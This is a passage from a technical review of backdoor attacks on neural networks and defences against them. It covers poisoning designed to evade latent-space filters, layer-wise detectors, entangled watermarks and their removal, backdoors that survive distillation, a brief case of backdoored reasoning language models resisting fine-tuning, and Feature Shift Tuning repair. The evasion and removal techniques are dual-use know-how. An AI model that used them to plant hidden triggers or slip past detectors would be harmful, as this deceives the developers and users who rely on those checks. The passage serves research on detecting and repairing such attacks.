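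The correctly labelled examples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and saves the full trigger for the attack. Because the partial triggers differ, the poisoned examples are also less likely to form one tight cluster. Qi and colleagues built two attacks this way. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses several small patches.

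### What four filters caught

The main experiments used a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled examples among 50,000 training images. Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer filters, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn checks whether two groups with different averages describe a class better than one group does. SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate how clean representations vary, so that the poison distorts the estimate less, and then looks for outliers.

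Each cell gives the share of mislabelled poisoned samples that the filter removed, then the attack success rate after retraining, both in per cent. "Blend" is the ordinary version of Adaptive-Blend.

| Filter | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | *BadNets* patch | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 89.0 | – / 76.5 | – / 99.9 | – / 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 / 58.6 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 10.0 / 93.1 |
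| Activation clustering | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 78.2 | 99.1 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 / 5.7 | 6.9 / 69.0 | 100.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 91.6% for both adaptive attacks, before and after filtering, against 92.0% for a network trained without poison.

Only the SPECTRE row is useful for judging Adaptive-Blend's design, because activation clustering and SCAn also missed all of the ordinary Blend poison. Activation clustering found none of the poison from one other ordinary backdoor and only about a third from three more. When Qi and colleagues doubled the ordinary Blend poison to 300 examples, activation clustering found 85% of it. Using few poisoned examples is apparently enough to defeat clustering, but SPECTRE removed 84% of the Blend poison even when there were only 50 examples.

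*BadNets* is an imperfect comparison for Adaptive-Patch because the two attacks use different patches. Qi and colleagues therefore also tested the Adaptive-Patch triggers without the correctly labelled examples. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned examples in that version, but none in the full attack.

Hiding triggered inputs among clean ones makes the attack less successful. With no correctly labelled triggered examples, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 89.0% of the time before filtering, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. With 150, success fell to 76.5% and SPECTRE removed 6.9%. With 450, success fell to 56.5% and SPECTRE removed none. An attacker can't make up the loss by adding much more poison, because the attacks became much easier to detect at around 1,000 mislabelled examples. A trigger that appears so often gives the network a strong pattern to learn, however the other triggered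 examples are labelled.

The results were also weaker in other settings. With a VGG network, spectral signatures removed more than half the poison from both attacks. On traffic signs, the same defense removed 43% of the poison for Adaptive-Blend and 74% for Adaptive-Patch, but also discarded 18% to 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE detected neither attack on traffic signs, but it also missed ordinary Blend there.

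Even on CIFAR-10, the overlap was incomplete. The silhouette scores were 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for six ordinary backdoors. When Qi and colleagues gave a linear classifier the true labels, the distances of clean and triggered examples from its boundary still followed different distributions. The last layer therefore still contained information about the trigger, although a defender doesn't have those labels and so can't use this test directly.

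### Looking beyond the last layer

The filters in these tests look at the last hidden layer. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked at the other layers and found that the layers at which triggered and clean inputs separate depend on the attack. For example, in a version of *BadNets* where triggered images of each class get the label of the next class, the two groups separated in shallow and middle layers and then merged in deeper ones. As with the yellow-square filter described earlier, overlap in the last layer doesn't imply overlap throughout the network.

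The evidence for this comes from t-SNE plots, which can mislead, but the detection rates support it. Activation clustering found 0.04% of the poison from this backdoor, while FLARE, a detector Hou and colleagues built to use all the hidden layers, found 100% with no false positives. The plots can make triggered inputs look better hidden than they are. For WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the image, the plots of the corresponding version showed no clear separation in most layers, yet FLARE found 96% of the poison.

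FLARE takes the most unusual activation from every feature map (the output of one convolutional filter) in every hidden layer and combines these values into one long list for each training example. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters. As the clustering algorithm requires denser groups, triggered examples tend to stay together because they share the trigger, while clean examples break up. FLARE treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. The last few layers can make this split less reliable because they separate the clean classes, so FLARE drops as many of them as necessary.

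Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE on Adaptive-Patch, where it found 92.1% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. But they poisoned 10% of the training set, compared with 0.3% in Qi and colleagues' main experiments, and Qi and colleagues had already found that their attacks are no longer well hidden at about 2%. FLARE did work at rates down to 2%, but against five other backdoors. At 10%, missing 7.9% of the 5,000 poisoned images leaves almost 400, more than twice the 150 that had been enough to plant the backdoor at 0.3%. Hou and colleagues report detection rates for this test, not attack success after retraining.

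Another group of detectors checks inputs while the model is in use. At each layer, they measure how close an input is to clean examples of the class that the network finally predicts. A triggered dog that the network classifies as an aeroplane starts further from the clean aeroplanes than a real aeroplane does. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares each input only with clean inputs of its predicted class and gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well. The paper reports results on CIFAR-10 as F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its detector scored 93.7% for Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% for Adaptive-Patch, while an earlier version without these changes scored 69.4% and 79.3%. SCAn caught no triggered inputs.

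These scores come from a test set in which half the inputs had the trigger. Mo and colleagues set the detector to flag about 5% of clean inputs. If one input in a thousand had the trigger, there would be about 50 false alarms for each correct one. The detector also needs 200 clean examples per class. *TED++* (2025) uses five per class. It relies on the same principle, that deviations too small to notice in any one layer can add up to a recognisable path across all of them.

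Attackers who control training can respond by hiding the trigger in several layers at once. In *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) found significant differences between clean and triggered representations at several levels of ordinarily trained backdoored networks. Adding a penalty on those differences to the training loss helped backdoors evade three detectors that rely on them. Inspecting more layers therefore helps defenders most against attackers who can only poison data.

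### Evading a filter and surviving a repair

A backdoor that gets past every filter may still be easy to repair. Hou et al. and Mo et al. tested only detection on the adaptive attacks, but Qi et al. also tried some repairs, which they report in an appendix.

One repair reconstructed the trigger by trigger inversion and then trained the network to ignore it. This reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate from 97.5% to 2.2%, although none of the four filters had brought it below 93%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.2%. The same repair reduced the success rate of the ordinary *BadNets* patch to 1.7% and left clean accuracy at 90.3%. Removing the backdoor designed to overlap therefore lowered clean accuracy by about one point more, though part of that difference may come from the different patches.

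The repair that uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher left attack success at 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch and 3.1% for the *BadNets* patch, so the adaptive backdoor survived somewhat better here. Clean accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points for both, which suggests that most of the loss came from the repair itself. Fine-pruning failed on both, leaving attack success at 99.5% and 88.9%. Trigger inversion barely weakened either Adaptive-Blend or ordinary Blend.

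Conversely, a backdoor can be easy to find but hard to repair. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes backdoors in language models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. A spectral detector reached an AUC of 0.992 when the attack was only partly trained. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Once the attack was fully trained, the AUC fell to 0.587 on a task with two possible answers, because the strongest direction in the representations now matched the difference between the two clean classes. A different probe that did not need to know the trigger still reached 0.985. However, fine-tuning on 9,000 clean examples at standard learning rates left attack success at 99% or more. Only a higher learning rate combined with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during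 training, fully removed the backdoor.

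## Watermarks designed so that removing them costs accuracy

An owner who has planted a backdoor in a model as a watermark can test a suspected copy by querying it with triggered inputs. If the suspected model gives the owner's chosen label far more often than an unrelated model would, it is probably stolen. The owner therefore wants the backdoor to survive a thief's attempts to remove it.

A thief who has a model's weights can try to remove its watermark by pruning or fine-tuning them. A thief who can only query the model can train a new network on its answers to a set of inputs, which is called model extraction. Extraction tends to remove watermarks even if the thief doesn't know about them, because ordinary queries don't contain the trigger. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (2019) reports that distillation, a related method, removed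 the watermarks from all existing methods. Its countermeasure was to tie the watermark more closely to the main task.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into Entangled Watermark Embedding. The researchers wanted the watermark to pass into extracted copies and any attempt to remove it to reduce the copy's accuracy.

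### A shared neuron that does not survive copying

Jia and colleagues start with a tiny network in which the watermark and the task share a neuron. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the network should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, it should also answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, a value that never occurs in the task. Writing R(z) for max(0, z), the owner's network computes

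s = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers 1 if s is positive. On the task's inputs, s simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct. When x₂ = −1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, so s equals x₁ and the answer is again 1.

The third neuron is active on every clean input and is essential to the watermark. A thief who pruned it would make s always positive and ruin the model's performance on the clean task. By the standard of the pruning-aware attack, this watermark is well protected.

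But the watermark does not survive extraction. A copy trained on the owner's answers to ordinary inputs computes 0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1. This is close to x₁ + x₂ − 1 on the task, but at x₂ = −1 it is at most −0.04, so the copy answers 0.

The copy could not have learned the watermark, because on ordinary inputs the owner's network gives exactly the same answers as a network without one. A watermark can pass into a copy only if it affects the answers the thief collects, and sharing a neuron with the clean task doesn't guarantee that it will.

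Jia and colleagues also trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, using a small white square as the trigger. With ordinary training, digits with the square activated a different and smaller set of neurons than clean digits did. They concluded that networks tend to learn the watermark and the task almost as two separate models.

### Rewarding overlap at each layer

Their remedy rewards intermingling, as measured by the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N points xᵢ with group labels yᵢ, it is

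SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

Suppose we pick a neighbour for each point at random, with closer points more likely to be picked. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the neighbour belongs to the point's own group. If the groups are far apart, this probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two large groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the probability is about one half and the loss is about 0.69. The temperature T sets how quickly the chance of being picked falls with distance.

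Entangled Watermark Embedding compares marked inputs, X_w, with clean inputs of the target class, X_t. It subtracts the soft nearest neighbour loss from the ordinary classification loss, so that training rewards mixing:

L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNL([X_w⁽ˡ⁾, X_t⁽ˡ⁾], Y′, T⁽ˡ⁾).

Here l runs over the layers, Y′ records which inputs are marked, and κ sets the weight of the overlap. Training alternates between ordinary batches, where κ is 0, and batches that combine marked inputs with clean target-class inputs, where κ is positive. Training also adjusts a separate temperature for each layer. The owner puts the trigger where it most affects the overlap, and may alter the marked inputs slightly to make them easier to mix in.

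In the tiny network, the shared neuron outputs between 2 and 3 on clean inputs but 1 on marked ones. The task determines how the network uses outputs between 2 and 3, but not what it does when the output is 1. The overlap term would penalise this difference between clean and marked inputs. If marked inputs have nearly the same representations as clean target-class inputs, the later layers will tend to treat both the same way. For the watermark to carry over to a copy, the copy still has to learn similar features itself, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

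Comparing marked inputs only with the target class also avoids a problem with Tan and Shokri's discriminator, which compared triggered inputs with clean inputs of every class. Marked and target-class inputs have the same label, so they can overlap up to the final layer without causing errors. The conflict arises in the source class, from which the owner takes the images to mark. A marked image and its original may differ only by a small square, yet the network has to give them different labels.

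Jia and colleagues checked for this overlap in several ways. Marked and clean inputs activated more similar sets of neurons, their clusters overlapped in plots of the two main directions of variation, and a standard measure of similarity between representations rose with κ. These results show that marked and clean inputs have nearby representations and share neurons, but the researchers did not compare the directions that the watermark and the task use.

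### How much of the watermark survived extraction

To test extraction, Jia and colleagues gave the thief the network's architecture and the owner's training inputs without their labels. The thief labelled the inputs by querying the owner's model, then trained a new network on the labelled inputs. In the table, "ordinary" means a watermark trained without the overlap term. Watermark success is the share of marked inputs that get the target label, minus the share that get it from a model without a watermark.

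| Task | Owner's accuracy, ordinary → entangled | Entangled watermark in owner's model | Watermark in copy, ordinary → entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03% → 98.91% | 99.9% | 0.31% → 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.48% → 90.31% | 87.83% | 8.96% → 58.10% |
| Spoken words | 98.11% → 97.50% | 96.49% | 3.55% → 41.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 91.64% → 88.33% | 94.24% | 5.68% → 24.63% |
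| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.82% → 85.41% | 25.74% | 7.83% → 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 54.11% → 53.85% | 67.87% | 8.31% → 21.55% |

On average, the entangled watermark survived on 38.39% of marked inputs, compared with 5.77% for the ordinary one. Planting it lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.81 points on average, mostly because of a 3.31-point loss on Fashion-MNIST with a ResNet. This loss is separate from any accuracy a thief would lose by removing the watermark.

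The watermark survived on about 22% of marked inputs on average in the ResNets, compared with 55% in the other networks. ResNets add each block's input to its output, so differences between marked and clean inputs can bypass the layers that are supposed to blend them. Forcing the two kinds of input to overlap anyway risks making the model misclassify clean images. For ResNets, Jia and colleagues took the marked images from a different dataset, such as handwritten digits for a clothing classifier.

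On CIFAR-10, the watermark worked on only about a quarter of marked inputs even in the owner's model. In the copy, it worked on an average of 18.74%, with a spread of 12 points. Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner could still establish theft at 95% confidence with just under 100 queries at that average rate, or about 30 if the rate were above 23%.

The owner can trade accuracy for a stronger watermark by raising κ or using marked batches more often. On Fashion-MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark if training used more than three ordinary batches per marked batch, and accuracy dropped sharply if training used fewer than one. The method also requires training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

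### What removal cost the thief in the original tests

Jia and colleagues then tried to remove the watermark from extracted copies of the model. Of their attacks, pruning best fit their prediction that removal would reduce accuracy. It could not bring the watermark's success rate below 20% without lowering accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, because the watermark used neurons that were also active on clean inputs. But they did not prune an unwatermarked copy by the same amount, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from this overlap.

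Fine-pruning did much less damage to the accuracy of the thief's model. Pruning about half the neurons reduced watermark success to around 20% before accuracy suffered. Jia and colleagues count this as a failed removal because the owner could still prove theft at that rate. But the watermark's overlap with the clean task had not prevented the thief from weakening it with almost no loss of accuracy.

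The thief in this test also retrained on labels from the owner's watermarked model, which Jia and colleagues say still carry information about the watermark. In another of their experiments, a thief added a second watermark to the copy, and the owner fine-pruned it using labels from the original model, which had never contained that watermark. Pruning less than 10% of the neurons removed the thief's watermark but left the owner's in place. They say the owner can do this even if the thief also uses the entangled method. It seems that much of the watermark's protection against fine-pruning came from the labels rather than the overlap.

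Jia and colleagues reply that a thief with labels from another source could train their own model instead. That is reasonable if the thief has a full training set, but repairing a model may require far fewer labels than training one.

Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, searches for a class that the model will assign to images from all other classes after an unusually small change. It gives each model an anomaly index and flags any model that scores above 2. On Fashion-MNIST, the model with an ordinary watermark scored 8.84 and the one with an entangled watermark scored 1.24, so Neural Cleanse gave the thief no trigger to remove. The overlap between watermark and task features may not be the main reason. The owner marks images from only one source class, sometimes with large changes, while Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that works on every class.

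The thief could also adapt the attack to the watermark. In one test, the thief knew the trigger and every setting except the source and target classes, guessed those two, and trained the copy to separate marked inputs from clean ones. A wrong guess reduced watermark success from 48.81% to 22.82% on Fashion-MNIST and from 41.62% to 30.14% on digits. A correct guess reduced it to 6.34% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.08% on digits. Jia and colleagues don't report how these attacks affected the copy's accuracy, but they note that ten classes give 90 possible pairs to try.

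The thief can also leave the watermark in the copy and refuse to answer suspicious queries. Two standard anomaly detectors caught 99.9% and 92.8% of the marked Fashion-MNIST inputs, but they also blocked enough ordinary inputs to reduce accuracy by 7.0 and 8.6 points. This loss hurts the thief, but it comes from the detectors' false alarms, not from any change to the network.

### Whether the promised cost held in later tests

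Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven watermarks against a wide range of attacks and found that none was robust. They counted a watermark as removed if the stolen model lost no more than five points of accuracy and the watermark's success rate fell below a level that unmarked models would rarely exceed.

The entangled watermark survived the attack it was designed for, in which the thief trains a new network of the same architecture from scratch on the owner's answers. This held on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. The watermark did not survive transfer learning, in which the thief starts with a network trained on other images and adapts it using the owner's answers. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark sits in simple features computed by the early layers. A network that already has its own early features is less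 likely to learn the owner's.

Jia and colleagues had reported that their watermark survived transfer learning, but in their test the thief adapted a stolen copy, which already contained the watermark, to a different set of traffic signs. Lukas and colleagues' test started with a network that had never contained the watermark.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each watermark lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. This is the best independent evidence that overlap increases the accuracy lost in removal, but the difference is small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because Lukas and colleagues picked the best attack for each watermark separately and did not subtract the accuracy an unmarked model would lose under the same attack.

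They also found that planting this watermark can harm the owner's model more than its average accuracy shows, because the model may forget a whole class. Forgetting one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Transfer learning on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 images. A thief with the weights may need much less data. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, removed the watermark from a CIFAR-10 classifier using 1,000 correctly labelled images, 2% of the size of the training set. Their method has two main stages:

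1. Search for artificial images that the network assigns to each class. Because the network has memorised the marked inputs, some of these images activate the watermark's features.
2. Fine-tune the network to give those images other labels, while keeping its answers on clean images.

To protect accuracy, the method also identifies the likely target class and separates images that seem related to the watermark from those that resemble normal data.

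Lu and colleagues attacked five watermarks that each use a single target class. The table gives accuracy before and after each attack, and whether the watermark survived.

| Watermark | No attack | Neural Dehydration | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pattern | 93.8% | 93.1%, removed | 86.4%, removed |
| Added noise | 94.1% | 93.1%, removed | 87.4%, survived |
| Unrelated images | 93.7% | 92.7%, removed | 85.9%, survived |
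| Piracy-resistant | 93.3% | 91.4%, removed | 69.5%, removed |
| Entangled | 94.0% | 93.3%, removed | 88.9%, survived |

Removing the entangled watermark with Neural Dehydration reduced accuracy by 0.7 points, the same as removing a simple added pattern and less than removing any of the other three watermarks. If overlap made removal more damaging, this loss should have been the largest of the five. Fine-pruning failed to remove the entangled watermark and reduced accuracy by about 5 points, but it reduced accuracy even more in the other four models, so that loss can't be attributed to overlap.

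The loss of accuracy depended more on the removal method and the thief's data. Neural Dehydration also removed the entangled watermark using only its artificial images, and accuracy dropped to 90.7%. Another attack, which strongly shrinks the weights and then retrains the network, removed the watermark with the same 1,000 images but reduced accuracy to 68.2%. Lukas and colleagues had tried the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 with a third of the training set, and it removed the watermark within their five-point limit on lost accuracy.

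Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, found an attack that needs few resources and does not reconstruct the trigger. They noted that a marked image starts as an ordinary image of one class and gets the label of another, so the network must learn a decision boundary between the original and the marked version. Overlap with the target class does not remove this boundary. Their attack makes large changes to some clean images, gives them random labels, and fine-tunes the network on these and ordinary examples. It also resets the final layer and pushes that layer's weights away from their old values.

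With 5% of the training data, this attack reduced the entangled watermark's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.88% to 8.75%, below the 17.53% that Xiao and colleagues measured in models without the watermark. Accuracy fell from 91.98% to 91.44%. Planting the watermark had lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, nearly three times as much as removing it did. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack reduced watermark success from 99.95% to 10.55% and accuracy by about 2 points. Removing an ordinary blended-image backdoor with the same attack lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNette, so again the entangled design did not clearly increase the accuracy lost in removal.

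Xiao and colleagues say that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks, but their CIFAR-10 results are mixed. Fine-pruning left the watermark at 99.99%, but three other methods reduced it to between 13% and 24% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points. On ImageNette, the same three left it at 69% or more, so the earlier methods may work less well on larger images.

A later watermark, MEA-Defender, could also be removed with little loss of accuracy. Its marked images combine two classes, and according to *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024), its training ties these images to the main task by making their output distributions similar. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adding the watermark lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 7.6 points. Their attack then reduced the watermark's success rate from 96.5% to 7.6% and lowered the stolen model's accuracy by about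 half a point. *SEW* (2026), which proposes another watermark, treats removal by fine-tuning or pruning with a little clean data as an ordinary threat that leaves the model usable.

### Whether overlap explains survival through copying

The case that overlap helps watermarks survive copying by model extraction is stronger. Xiao and colleagues score overlap by comparing the average representation of marked inputs with that of clean inputs at every layer and taking the smallest absolute cosine. Across several watermarks and backdoors, those with higher scores survived extraction better, and survival dropped sharply below a score of about 0.3. Even a simple sticker backdoor transferred well when its score was high enough.

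They also tested the effect of overlap more directly with their own watermark, which gives a single label to images from several classes unrelated to the task. They trained CIFAR-10 models with this watermark, using different additions to the loss, and then extracted each model.

| Addition to the training loss | Overlap score | Owner's accuracy | Watermark in copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% |
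| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% |
| Similarity of average representations | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% |
| Compactness of the marked group | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% |
| Similarity and compactness | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% |

Both ways of increasing overlap helped the watermark survive, but the soft nearest neighbour loss reduced the owner's accuracy by 3.6 points, while the simpler similarity term reduced it by 0.4. Xiao and colleagues argue that copying fails if marked and clean representations are perpendicular at any layer, but overlap can't be the whole explanation. The version with a score of 0.04, almost perpendicular in at least one layer, survived better than the version with 0.19. Keeping the marked inputs close to one another apparently helps too.

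They also offer a theoretical reason why overlap should protect a watermark from removal. For a simple type of network, they prove that a higher overlap score guarantees a larger minimum overlap between the gradients for marked and clean inputs. But a large gradient overlap only means that training on clean data changes the network's answers to marked inputs. That change could strengthen the watermark or erase it. Liu and colleagues had expected this kind of connection to help fine-tuning remove backdoors.

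The new watermark withstood the attack that had removed the others. After the attack on the owner's CIFAR-10 model, 96.67% of marked inputs still received either the watermark's label or one predictable alternative, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. In extracted copies, 75% to 79% of marked inputs still received one of those two labels, depending on how the thief had chosen the queries. But the attack exploits the boundary between an image and its marked version, which this watermark was designed not to have, so an attack aimed at the new design might work better.

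### A backdoor meant to survive distillation

An attacker can use the same property. Developers often download a large "teacher" model and use distillation to train a smaller "student" to match its output probabilities. A backdoored teacher might pass its backdoor on to the student, even if the developer uses only clean data. This is hard for the attacker to arrange because they don't know the student's architecture, the distillation method or the developer's data.

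Earlier attacks simulated distillation with stand-in student models and optimised the trigger until it transferred. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, argue that many of the resulting triggers are adversarial perturbations, changes to the input that can fool a network even if it has no backdoor. A student that misclassifies such inputs may therefore not have inherited a backdoor from its teacher.

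They therefore require a weak trigger, one that raises the share of inputs a clean model assigns to the target class by no more than a small margin, such as 10 percentage points. The attacker trains a clean teacher, then fine-tunes it with this trigger at a very low learning rate. Wang and Zhao distilled such teachers into students with various architectures, using several datasets and distillation methods, and report high attack success rates without simulating any students. The trigger alone can't explain these rates, because it has little effect on clean models.

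Wang and Zhao attribute the transfer to coupling between the backdoor and the clean task. They suppose that training on both together at a high learning rate separates the backdoor from the clean task, so the teacher's answers on clean inputs contain almost no sign of the backdoor. Gentle fine-tuning would leave a slight bias in those answers for the student to learn.

Successful transfer supports part of this explanation because, as in the tiny network, a student trained only on clean inputs can inherit a backdoor only if the teacher's answers to them carry some trace of it. This shows coupling in the outputs, but it doesn't establish that the backdoor and the task share neurons or directions inside the teacher. Wang and Zhao infer the coupling from the transfer. A high success rate in students also doesn't measure removal cost, since a developer who distils a model in this setting is only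 trying to make it smaller.

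## Repairing overlapping backdoors by fine-tuning on clean data

Several of the attacks that removed entangled watermarks were forms of fine-tuning on clean data. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning barely weakened an ordinary backdoor. Min and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how many training examples the attacker poisoned. They say a backdoor planted with few poisoned examples overlaps with the features of the clean task, and this overlap keeps fine-tuning from removing it.

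### How the poisoning rate affects fine-tuning

Min and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of backdoor. The first two were the *BadNets* patch and Blended, which lays a faint picture over the whole image. The third used a different, nearly invisible trigger for each image, and the fourth was label-consistent, meaning every poisoned image kept its correct label. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 20%. The defender had 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set.

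At poisoning rates of at least 10% (5% for the label-consistent backdoor), retraining only the final classifier reduced attack success below 5% for all four backdoors and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It worked better than fine-tuning the whole network. At lower rates, both repairs failed. The table averages the results for the four backdoors at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
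|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Retrain only the classifier | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| Reset the classifier, then tune the whole network | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Reset and freeze the classifier, then tune the extractor | 91.81% | 15.11% |

The averages combine very different results. Full fine-tuning reduced the image-specific backdoor from 50% to 13% at the lowest poisoning rate but left the *BadNets* patch above 99% at both rates. Even the most effective repair in the table left the label-consistent backdoor at 65% at a 1% poisoning rate. Plain fine-tuning and classifier-only retraining showed the same split between high and low rates in two larger networks and on German traffic signs.

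The explanation is based on t-SNE plots of the Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images form their own cluster. At 1%, they mix with clean images of the target class, so retraining only the classifier cannot remove the backdoor. Full fine-tuning can also change the features, but in the plots the triggered images were still mixed with the clean ones afterwards.

Resetting the classifier to random weights creates errors for fine-tuning to correct. If the classifier is still trainable, the easiest correction is probably to fit it to the existing features, which then change little. If it is frozen, only the extractor can correct the errors, so the features have to change, but accuracy falls.

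### Feature Shift Tuning

To move the features without that loss of accuracy, Min and colleagues developed Feature Shift Tuning. It lets the classifier learn but penalises it for resembling the old one:

min over θ and w of E[L(f(w; φ(θ; x)), y)] + α⟨w, w_old⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖.

Here φ(θ; x) is the representation that an extractor with weights θ computes for a clean image x. The new classifier has weights w, the backdoored one had weights w_old, and L is the ordinary classification loss. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ measures how much the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

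The constraint keeps the new weights as long as the old ones. Without it, training could keep lowering the penalty by making w longer and longer in the opposite direction. With both lengths fixed, the inner product is ‖w_old‖² times the cosine between the two classifiers, so only the angle matters. The procedure is short:

1. Replace the classifier with random weights and keep the extractor.
2. On each batch of clean images, update the extractor to reduce the classification loss, and update the classifier to reduce the loss plus the penalty.
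3. Rescale the classifier to its old length, and repeat for about ten passes through the data.

The penalty changes the extractor only indirectly, through training on the clean images. Suppose the old classifier computes its aeroplane score with the weights (1, 0). A clean aeroplane has the representation (3, 0) and a dog with a yellow sticker has (3, 0.2), so both score 3. If the penalty changes the weights to (0, 1), the extractor must learn to raise the second coordinate for images with wings and sky so that aeroplanes are still recognised. No training image trains it to do the same for a yellow sticker. If the dog's representation stays at (3, 0.2), its aeroplane score drops to 0.2.

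Feature Shift Tuning can only remove the backdoor if the dog with the sticker and the aeroplane still differ somewhere in the layers that training changes. If the sticker produced exactly the same activations as wings and sky from an early layer onwards, training would shift the dog's features along with the aeroplanes', and the model would still classify the dog as an aeroplane. So when the method removes a backdoor, the overlap can't have been complete.

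As Min and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising α from 0 to 0.1, attack success for the *BadNets* patch and Blended fell rapidly below 5%. Raising α further lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Across 19 combinations of backdoor and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the method lowered average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 82.1% to 0.4% and accuracy from 97.4% to 96.2%. Even with only 50 clean images, overall attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 2%.

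The method needed adjusting for VGG networks because their classifier has several layers. Penalising only the last layer did not remove the backdoors, but penalising all the classifier's layers lowered average attack success to 6.2%. With a large pretrained transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. The penalty added little there, since resetting the classifier and tuning the whole model without it lowered attack success to 1.9%, with slightly better accuracy.

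The result was the opposite on traffic signs, where resetting the classifier left average attack success at 67% and freezing the reset classifier left it at 44%. With both methods, attack success could rise again as tuning continued. Forcing the features to fit a random classifier is therefore not a reliable repair, even though it worked well on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors built to overlap

Adaptive-Blend was a harder test. This attack leaves the correct label on some triggered images to hide them among clean ones. Feature Shift Tuning reduced its success rate from 83.03% to 1.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.86% to 94.35%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 92.4% to 0.7% and accuracy rose by one percentage point.

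Judging whether Adaptive-Blend's design made repair harder requires comparing it with an ordinary backdoor. Min and colleagues planted Adaptive-Blend at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and their closest match is ordinary Blended at 0.5%. The table gives attack success after each repair, then the percentage points of clean accuracy lost.

| Repair | Blended | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 83.0% |
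| Adversarial neuron pruning | 7.9%, 3.5 lost | 3.9%, 2.0 lost |
| Adversarial unlearning | 15.7%, 3.5 lost | 15.5%, 2.9 lost |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 29.3%, 3.0 lost | 42.3%, 1.3 lost |
| Natural-gradient fine-tuning | 10.0%, 3.3 lost | 28.5%, 1.6 lost |
| Reset classifier, tune everything | 49.8%, 0.7 lost | 48.7%, 0.1 gained |
| Reset and freeze classifier | 6.5%, 2.6 lost | 10.3%, 1.2 lost |
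| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.1%, 1.3 lost | 1.4%, 0.5 lost |

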